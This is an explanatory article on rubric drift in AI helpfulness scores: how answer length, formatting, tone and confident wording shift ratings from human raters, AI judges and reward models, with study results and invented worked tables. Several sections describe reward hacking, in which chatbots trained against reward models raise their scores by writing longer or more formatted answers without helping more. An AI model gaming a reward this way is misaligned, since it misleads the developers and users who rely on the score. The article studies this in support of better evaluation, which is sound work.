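# Rubric drift in helpfulness evaluation: how length, style and safety preferences enter a single score

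## What does a helpfulness score measure, and how can it drift?

A helpfulness score is a rating, or a choice between two answers, meant to show how well an AI model's answer serves the person who asked for it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these scores to rank models, decide which version to release, and train the next version. The rater is the person or AI model that assigns the score. The rubric is the written instructions for the rater on what to reward and how to use the scale.

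An answer's length, layout, tone and caution can all affect its helpfulness score, whether or not the rubric's writers intended that. Rubric drift occurs when how much these qualities count changes from one year or version of an evaluation to the next, while the score is still called "helpfulness".

### Who produces the scores

Many raters are paid annotators. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which presents a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used about 200 annotators in the United States to score some 37,000 answers. The annotators first took a training course and a test on 35 sample answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used crowdworkers with much looser instructions. They picked the more "helpful and honest" of two answers, and the researchers largely let them use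 their own intuitions about what helpful meant.

Members of the public rate answers too. On the website Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two models and votes for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Voters pick the answer they prefer, without a formal rubric.

The other raters are machines. A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to do an annotator's job. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach against human votes. A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data to score new answers. They then often train a chatbot to raise that score, so a quirk in the original ratings can end up in the chatbot's behaviour. Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer partly because models trained on earlier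 datasets could learn to favour longer answers just for their length.

Arena votes can affect more than a model's place on the leaderboard. Model makers test unreleased versions on Arena under codenames, and LMArena, as the company was then called, wrote that votes had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. The company sells evaluations to those labs, so it has a motive to emphasize its influence, but the codenamed tests do show that developers look at votes before they release a model.

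### Rating one answer or choosing between two

HelpSteer's annotators scored each answer by itself on a scale from 0 to 4, while Arena's voters compare two answers and pick a winner. Arena turns those choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *s*. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths and equals 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

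Comparing models in pairs takes many judgments, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single ratings require fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warned that they may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons if the judge changes. For example, a harsh rater who takes a point off every answer lowers all the single ratings, but the deduction doesn't change that rater's choices between pairs because it applies equally to both answers.

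### Two definitions of helpfulness

HelpSteer's guidelines define the overall score as "how useful and helpful the overall response is." Under the level descriptions, a 4 goes to an answer that fits the spirit of the request completely, and a 2 to one that misses the user's overall goal in some way. They don't specify how much a factual error should lower a clear answer's score, or whether a thorough reply beats a quick one when both would do. Annotators scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, and those four scores together account for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), calls this holistic scoring, in which the rater gives one overall judgement and weighs the different qualities privately.

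A judge prompt from Amazon Web Services is far more explicit. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) gave their judges twelve factors to consider when scoring helpfulness, including "Appropriate style and format" and "Conciseness vs. elaboration as needed". So a judge that takes a point off for a cluttered layout is following instructions. But the list has no weights, so the judge has to decide how much each factor counts, as well as what is "appropriate" or "needed". The list doesn't mention factual accuracy by name, since the researchers scored correctness separately.

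The human annotators in the same study saw different instructions from the judges. They were asked to rate how helpful most users would find the output, on the same seven-level scale but without a list of factors. The paper describes the rubric as the same for people and judges, and the annotators' training may have closed some of the gap. Still, predicting what most users would think is a different task from working through twelve factors, even though both scores are called helpfulness.

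### A score as a weighted sum

A simple model makes the problem easier to discuss. Suppose that every score comes from

score = *a* × (task success) + *b* × (length) + *c* × (formatting) + *d* × (caution) + error

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are weights, and the error covers mood, luck and whatever else varies from one rating to the next. Leakage is a weight that the rubric's writers did not intend, for instance a positive *b* when they meant length to count for nothing in itself. Drift is a change in the weights.

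Real raters are less regular than this. Extra length probably helps up to a point and then hurts, and a bulleted list suits some questions better than others. But researchers do use the general form. Spiliopoulou and colleagues modeled a judge's score as a multiple of the human score, plus a fixed amount for that judge and a bonus for the judge's own answers. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added answer length and counts of headers, bold passages and list items to its ranking model to estimate each model's strength with those features held constant. On hard prompts, applying this "style control" to the same votes moved Llama 3.1 405B up to third place.

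This invented example uses a ten-point scale, with task success running from 0 to 10 and length counted in hundreds of words. It sets *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, and assumes that formatting and caution together add 0.5 for every model. The scores are averages over many questions, so the error is close to zero.

| Model | Task success | Average length | Score with *b* = 0.3 | Score with *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
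| Old version | 7.0 | 200 words | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Longer version | 7.0 | 400 words | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Better version | 7.5 | 200 words | 7.1 | 6.7 |

In the column for *b* = 0.3, releasing the longer version raises the average from 6.7 to 7.3, although users get exactly as much help as before. Even if task success had fallen to 6.5, the longer version would have scored 6.9 and looked like an improvement. This is not drift, because the weights did not change. The score already rewarded length, and the answers became longer. Collecting more ratings would not fix this, because averaging reduces random error but does not change *b*.

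Now suppose a new judge with *b* = 0.1 replaces the old one. The old version's score drops to 6.3, even though its answers have not changed. The better version, which had ranked second to the longer one, now ranks first. This is drift, and here it is an improvement because length affects the new judge's scores less, but it still makes scores from before and after the switch incomparable.

Under this model, forced choices can be fragile because length, formatting, caution and chance decide the winner when two answers do the task equally well. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* when they rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering and asked the judge again. Direct choices between the two answers flipped in about 35% of cases, while preferences derived from separate scores flipped in about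 9%. On pairs built to be equally good, the judges gave identical separate scores at least 84% of the time but declared a tie in a direct comparison less than 8% of the time. All four judges were open models of modest size by today's standards, so the exact rates may not hold for other models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports the same mismatch for two small OpenAI models. Their average scores for two sets of answers did not differ significantly, but they still kept picking winners, often different ones when asked again.

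### Three sources of drift

The most visible source of drift is an edit to the rubric. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied companies' routine monitoring of their AI products, in which a judge scores a stream of answers and staff get an alert when the average falls. Li rewrote the scoring prompt to be stricter and found that this could make an unchanged product look worse.

Editing a rubric may also change a judge's verdicts much less than the writer expects. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on rubric artifacts, reversed the criterion in rubrics for 1,000 medical conversations without changing the conversations or answers. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict every time, but one model did so in 16.8% of the pairs and another in 32.2%. A small language model wrote the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty, but the researchers checked them by hand,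 and faulty rubrics are unlikely to explain a gap that size. The models seem to have mostly applied their own standard for a good answer instead of the rubric's.

Drift can also happen when raters come to interpret the same wording differently. People who grade AI outputs often revise their criteria as they see more outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. HelpSteer's wording, "useful and helpful", is vague enough to allow this. An annotator who at first found a 300-word answer thorough may find it too brief after a month of reading 800-word ones. The group of raters can also change, as it constantly does on a public site like Arena.

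The third source of drift is a new judge model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompts. Much like the model above, theirs treats a score as a weighted sum of criteria plus an offset, converted to a point on the scale. A new version can change any of these parts. If only the offset changes, the judge becomes harsher or more lenient overall, but the order of the proposals stays the same. If the weights change, some proposals change order, and no correction based on the old scores alone can restore the original order. The conversion can also flatten, giving different proposals the same score.

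Two of the three replacements had very different effects. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did, mostly because of a constant offset. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and switching to it changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal. Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the lost spread in its scores but made no difference to its predecessor's, so the effect of a prompt's wording can depend on the judge. The study used research proposals rather than chat answers, and it doesn't show that a new judge typically weighs length differently. It does rule out the common assumption that newer judges are simply stricter.

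### When length and style should count

Length and formatting can change how helpful a response is, so not all of their effect on the score is leakage. If a user asks for a one-sentence answer, a page of text is a worse answer. If a user wants to compare six phone plans on price and data, a table probably helps more than three paragraphs with the same facts.

HelpSteer's guidelines likewise tell annotators to judge verbosity against what the user would expect, so two answers of the same length can get different verbosity ratings. In one worked example, the task is to summarize a passage in two sentences. An answer that copies the passage's first sentence gets 0 for helpfulness, while two proper two-sentence summaries each get 4. In the weighted-sum model, keeping to a requested length belongs under task success, and the weight *b* should cover only any additional credit for length.

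Separating the two in real data is hard. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that their judges gave higher scores to longer answers, but that this link almost disappeared once they took human scores into account. The longer answers may really have been better, or people and judges may share a preference for length. In the second case, subtracting the human score removes the effect of that preference along with the effect of quality. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes people and judges share preferences of this kind, so the result cannot show which explanation is right.

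Whether an influence is legitimate therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers in testing call the construct. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a change from casual to formal language is irrelevant if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence, but highly relevant if the criterion is tone. Similarly, the Amazon helpfulness prompt lists formatting as a factor, while the correctness prompt from the same study tells the judge to ignore it, so a bonus for tidy headings would be intended in the helpfulness score but leakage in the correctness score.

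Arena is a harder case because it has no rubric stating what the votes should measure. If voters like bold text, that is part of the preference Arena measures. LMSYS introduced style control because it wanted to measure substance, which was a decision about what the score should measure. Arena now publishes its text leaderboard both with and without the control.

### Construct validity and agreement

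Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers had to defend measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked, "What constructs account for variance in test performance?" For a helpfulness score, the question is what makes some answers score higher than others. The testing textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* describes two ways a score can fail, by leaving out part of the construct or by letting in something else. Leakage is the second kind of failure. If accuracy is part of helpfulness, a score from a rater who never checks facts fails in the first way.

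AI researchers often don't show that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) notes that the usual evidence for an LLM judge's validity is its agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This is good evidence that a judge can stand in for such experts, but much weaker evidence that either the judge or the experts measure helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single number.

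Some of that agreement may have little to do with content. In their study of judge validity, Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, and these matched 67.4% of the human votes in Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench data. The voters may have been swayed by appearance, or better answers may tend to look different. Either way, a judge could match about two-thirds of those votes without assessing whether anything in the answers was true.

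Raters can also agree because they miss the same flaw. The crowdworkers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* often preferred answers with web links that did not work, despite explicit instructions to reward honesty. Clicking a link would have exposed the problem, but a second group that also did not click could have agreed with the first completely. A reward model trained on their choices would have learned to score answers with links higher, whether or not the links worked.

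## How much of a helpfulness score is length?

Length can enter a reward model the same way those unchecked web links did. If people choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, a reward model trained on their choices can improve its predictions just by favouring longer text. A chatbot trained to raise that model's scores can then do so by writing more. The size of the effect varies. In three training experiments from 2023, length accounted for between 47% and 98% of the gain in reward.

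### How a small preference grows

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran those experiments on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, using prompts designed to make one better than the other.

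| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

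The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly than the preference data did. The researchers generated eight answers to each question and measured the correlation between their lengths and their scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer was preferred 56% of the time, while the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72.

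The reward models had trouble learning from most pairs, and their confidence on those pairs stayed close to zero throughout training. In most of the pairs they learned easily, people had preferred the longer answer. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted the human choice only 61.5% of the time, and always picking the longer answer would achieve about half of that improvement over chance.

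The researchers then trained a chatbot against the reward using PPO, a method that adjusts a model to earn more reward but penalizes it for moving too far from where it started. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

To find out whether the answers had also improved in ways other than length, the researchers grouped them by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained, but this estimate is unreliable because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. In a run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, 15% remained. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

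### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / *L* − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length *L*, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward does not depend on what the answer says. Models trained on it still beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the normal reward did.

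The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models simulating human preferences. They may have been biased towards longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each question from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest. These answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons against the starting model, while answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition and led to more descriptive writing.

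These were small models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The more lasting problem with the test is that a higher win rate after training did not show that the reward model had learned anything useful beyond length.

### Correcting the reward model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency in reward models trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The correlation between length and score ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 across three base models. They calculated the correlations over a whole evaluation set rather than among answers to the same question, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from Singhal and colleagues.

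Their correction trained two reward models together. The smaller one received text scrambled with random noise, so that it would learn little besides length, and the researchers discarded it after training. The correlations in the larger model fell, but only to between 0.15 and 0.30. Human annotators still preferred the chatbot trained on the corrected reward to the normally trained one, giving it a 57% win rate with ties counted as half a win.

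Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, show that an overall accuracy figure can hide length bias. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of their test pairs, which also came from Anthropic's collection. A standard reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 had an overall accuracy of 66% on this data. It picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 48% of the time when it was the shorter one, slightly below chance.

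To correct this, they trained a small model to predict the reward from length alone. They then retrained the reward model to match human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small model's predictions. This brought the two accuracies to 69% and 66% without lowering overall accuracy. Subtracting a fixed amount for each token had helped much less, leaving them at 79% and 52%.

A fixed deduction per token will also tend to correct too little among short answers and too much among long ones, because the reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell.

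### What people reward without naming it

A study of human ratings suggests that training is not the only source of the preference for length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI with what they rewarded. It analysed data on 1,396 participants in 35 countries from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety, then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 ratings of answers from 21 models.

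The researchers measured twelve features of each answer and compared answers to the same message, adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen. Length had the largest weight, although the survey had never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points on average, compared with 3.69 for an answer one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt.

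Participants also thought longer answers were more factual and covered more viewpoints. They may have been right, but nobody independently checked the facts. The study measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalized words, and this count was barely related to how factual people thought an answer was. Some of the weight on length could therefore reflect real information that the other measures missed.

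The weight given to length also varies widely between people. The estimated average was 0.23 on a standardized scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The relative importance participants had assigned to the surveyed qualities did not predict that weight.

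The median answer in PRISM was 57 words, so "longer" often meant a full paragraph instead of a couple of sentences. The same people might not rate an 800-word answer higher than a 400-word one.

### The disagreement over current judges

Researchers disagree about whether AI judges still favour longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for every judge. They concluded that people checking a judge no longer need to put verbosity bias first when they use a standard pairwise prompt, but warned that they had tried only one prompt and one definition of the bias.

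Other recent work finds clear effects of length. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs in seven languages and found that ten of the judges favoured the longer answer more often than the humans did. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images and found that some strongly preferred a wordier answer with the same meaning.

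Newer judges may well be less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 in a very small judge, but only about 0.13 in stronger models from MiniMax. But that trend cannot explain the disagreement, because some of the same models appear on both sides. MiniMax M2.7, one of the models in the filler test, had the lowest verbosity figure in the 21-judge audit, at 0.0004. Four of PRIMEAPE's judges were also in the audit, and at least two of them favoured longer answers more than people did.

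Much of the difference probably comes from different definitions of length bias. A filler test changes an answer's length without adding anything useful. The audit looked at ordinary answers, which differ in many other ways, so a preference that matters mainly in close cases could be hard to see in its overall correlation. PRIMEAPE checked whether a judge favoured the longer answer more often than people did on the same pairs, so it does not count a preference for length as bias if people share it.

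*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias differently, as the gap between a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right and its accuracy when the shorter one is. By that definition, the uncorrected Gemma reward model had a length bias of 33 percentage points, and the corrected one about 3. A judge can have a large gap even if its verdicts correlate little with length overall.

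The judge's prompt could also matter. The audit asked each judge to choose between two answers, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had judges rank medical answers and score them against a rubric. Within the same question and judge, an answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher in one dataset. In a second dataset, of conversations, the difference was 0.68 points after two turns and 1.23 after six. These figures don't separate length bias from differences in content, because longer medical answers may cover more of what a patient needs.

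The labels used to check a judge can also contain a hidden preference for length. Chen and colleagues argue in their study of judge validity that the audit can be right about its judges even if the labels in some test sets correlate with length. If the preferred answers in a test set are usually longer, a judge that scores only by length will appear accurate. The preferred answers can also tend to be shorter, as they are in RewardBench after an attempt to control for length.

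The audit's figures are still surprisingly low. Its judges agreed with between 79% and 85% of the human votes that were not ties, and surface features alone can predict about two-thirds of MT-Bench's human votes. If length is one of those features, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with it. An error in matching verdicts to answers could produce a figure near zero, because the audit showed each pair in both orders and the two runs would cancel out if the lengths were not swapped along with the answers. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and others should be able to check once the researchers release every verdict, as they plan to. Until then, the filler tests are better evidence about whether judges reward padding.

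### Useful detail and padding

Raters may be right to prefer longer answers, because these often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits an answer's judged quality into "desirability", which does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. For example, someone who asks how to take a new medicine needs to know the dose, the timing and what to avoid. An answer that gives only the dose and timing would be better if it also said what to avoid, but not if it added a paragraph about the importance of good health.

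In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested padding and completeness separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added nothing of substance, so the right verdict was a tie. Three of the five judges favoured the longer version. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one, and all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Judges can therefore reward both completeness and padding. The second test was fairly easy, though, because text that stops abruptly looks broken. A polished answer that leaves out one important warning would be harder to catch.

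Soumik also had to check whether each verdict favored the longer answer, instead of counting how often judges chose the first answer. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs, so counting first-answer choices would have mixed a preference for length with a preference for position.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that models judging answers about images tended to favour the more informative answer even when it was wrong. The models were more than 65% accurate when this tendency misled them in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when the researchers raised that share to half.

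Removing the effect of length from a score can also remove credit for useful detail. The invented example below uses the weights from the earlier weighted-sum model, 0.8 for task success and 0.3 per hundred words, and leaves out formatting and caution.

| Answer | Words | Task success | Original score | Minus 0.3 per 100 words | Minus 0.62 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 6.0 | 5.25 | 4.80 | 4.32 |
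| Padded | 400 | 6.0 | 6.00 | 4.80 | 3.52 |
| Detailed | 400 | 7.0 | 6.80 | 5.60 | 4.32 |

Subtracting 0.3 makes the short and padded answers tie and keeps the detailed one ahead. But a developer who sees only scores and lengths doesn't know that 0.3 is the right number. If the data contain short and detailed answers but no padded ones, the score appears to rise by 0.62 for every hundred extra words, because the longer answers gain from both their useful detail and the bonus for length. Subtracting 0.62 per hundred words removes the link between length and score, but it also makes the detailed answer tie with the short one. A larger penalty would put the short answer first.

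Zhao and colleagues' method aims to remove the correlation between reward and length, but they acknowledge that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it, so the right correlation may not be zero. Their corrected reward models became less accurate on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. The researchers think this happened because the models could no longer use length as a shortcut. That is plausible, since chatbots trained with the corrected models also won more comparisons, but the models could also have become worse at recognizing useful detail.

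Adding a length penalty to the reward worked poorly for Singhal and colleagues. Training failed on WebGPT and Stack, and on RLCD it produced shorter answers that won only 44% of comparisons with those from normal training. They also tried removing pairs from the preference data until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length, then training a new reward model. This worked better only on Stack, where the resulting chatbot's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 257 with normal training, and won 57% of the time. On RLCD, the new reward model was almost as strongly tied to length as before, and on WebGPT its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

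## How do formatting, tone and confidence affect the score?

Longer answers usually contain more headings, lists and bold text, so an apparent preference for length may partly be a preference for layout. An answer's tone and how confident it sounds can also affect its score. Formatting, tone and confidence can each make an answer more useful, or make a poor one look better than it is.

### Formatting

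Formatting can make an answer easier to use. Numbered steps help readers keep their place in a recipe, and a separate block of code is easy to copy. But headings and bold text also make an answer look organised before anyone has read it, and a rater in a hurry may mistake that for careful work.

Soumik tested whether AI judges favour formatting when the content stays the same. For each of 50 questions, five judges compared an answer in plain prose with the same answer in markdown, the markup that chat apps display as headings, lists and bold text. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the correct verdict was always a tie because the content was identical. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge with no preference scores 0 and one that always picks markdown scores +1.

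| Judge | Bias, all topics | Maths and reasoning | Creative writing | Chose markdown in a 30-pair check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

The preference was generally strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, so the judges may have been responding partly to a real advantage. An equation on its own line, for example, is easier to follow than one in the middle of a paragraph. Each topic figure comes from only 20 comparisons per judge.

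To find out whether people shared the preference, Soumik and one volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and picked the version they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The two readers agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance, so the choice may have been close for them. But there were only two of them, and one had designed the test, so their choices can't show what readers in general prefer. The judges' preferences also happened to be stronger on these 30 pairs than in the full test. For example, Llama's bias was +0.70 on these pairs and +0.40 overall.

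Telling the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered the bias to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

Public voters also favour formatting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. Of the five formatting features they measured, bold text had the strongest link with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the other formatting features and for which models wrote the answers. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. The figure fell to 11% once the researchers also adjusted for length and language. Answers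 with a more varied vocabulary, which isn't visible at a glance, had 17% higher odds, so voters don't respond only to visual features.

The link between bold text and winning was strong for advice and summaries. For translations the estimate was negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These task figures are rough because the researchers sorted the requests by keyword. In a model that included only formatting, bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 7% when they had sent more. People may pay more attention to content as a conversation goes on, or the longer conversations may involve different people or questions, since people choose whether to continue. As Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge, the votes can't show whether bold text sways people or better answers contain more of it.

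A reward model can learn a strong preference for formatting from very little data. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers took a clean dataset and added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, always marking the formatted answer as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, and pairs with lists 1.4%. The reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. This probably happened because the model could get the added pairs right only by rewarding formatting, and little else in the data discouraged it. Real preference data are messier, so a slight bias among annotators won't always grow this much.

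### Tone

A warm tone can make an answer more helpful. Someone who has just failed an exam may find advice easier to take if it begins with sympathy. The same warmth adds nothing to an answer about a tax deadline, but it may still leave a good impression.

Arena used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and compared how often each tone won. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena thinks reflects requests such as "roast me". In those conversations, the harsh tone is part of what the user asked for.

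The comparison doesn't prove that cheerfulness wins votes, because the more cheerful models may also have given better answers. Emoji seem to matter less than tone. In the Compar:IA votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in emoji was associated with 3.5% higher odds of winning. The increase in odds was 11.5% for writing tasks and close to zero for explanations.

A model's tone on a voting site can differ from its tone elsewhere. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one that competed on Arena and one released to the public. An AI annotator compared their answers to the same prompts and picked the one that showed more of each trait. In almost every pair, the Arena version was more enthusiastic and more verbose, and it used more bold and italic text. Voters' preferences would probably have favoured that version,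 though the comparison doesn't show that Meta designed it to win votes.

### Confidence

Confident wording is useful when it tells the reader how far to trust an answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task people did with an AI partner. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the answers that were wrong, people accepted 34% of those answers instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct answers barely changed. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct answers, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The test included only a few dozen wrong answers, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

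If raters penalise hedges wherever they appear, developers may train models to drop the useful ones as well. An early experiment found that confident wording can also hide errors from raters. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use technical language or words suitable for a child. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

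| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. The crowdworkers marked errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often, even though they were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Complexity made little difference to the errors they marked. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

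The true difference between assertive and cautious answers is uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and the 300 answers included only about 60 in each of the five styles. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much less likely to be due to chance.

More assertive answers also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that either could influence the other, because a good answer may seem more assertive.

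AI judges also seem to penalise hedging, though the clearest evidence comes from outside chat. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, added hedges to confidently worded versions of 504 papers while keeping the emphatic words. Scores fell with all three AI reviewers (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports the same pattern for job interviews. All seven models it compared scored hedged answers lower than confident ones. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, averaging 2.44 for hedged answers and 3.74 for confident ones. Some employers may want candidates to sound confident, but hedges can also change what an answer means. One hedged answer said Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time grows, is "mainly" about the worst case. The confident version left out "mainly" and was less accurate,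 because programmers also use the notation for average cases.

### Well-written answers with false facts

Raters who rely on how an answer reads may prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, sometimes correctly and sometimes with deliberate flaws, and edited the answers by hand. Crowdworkers, two AI judges and experts with at least a master's degree then compared the answers in pairs. The ratings below use the Elo system from chess, in which a higher number means more wins.

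| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

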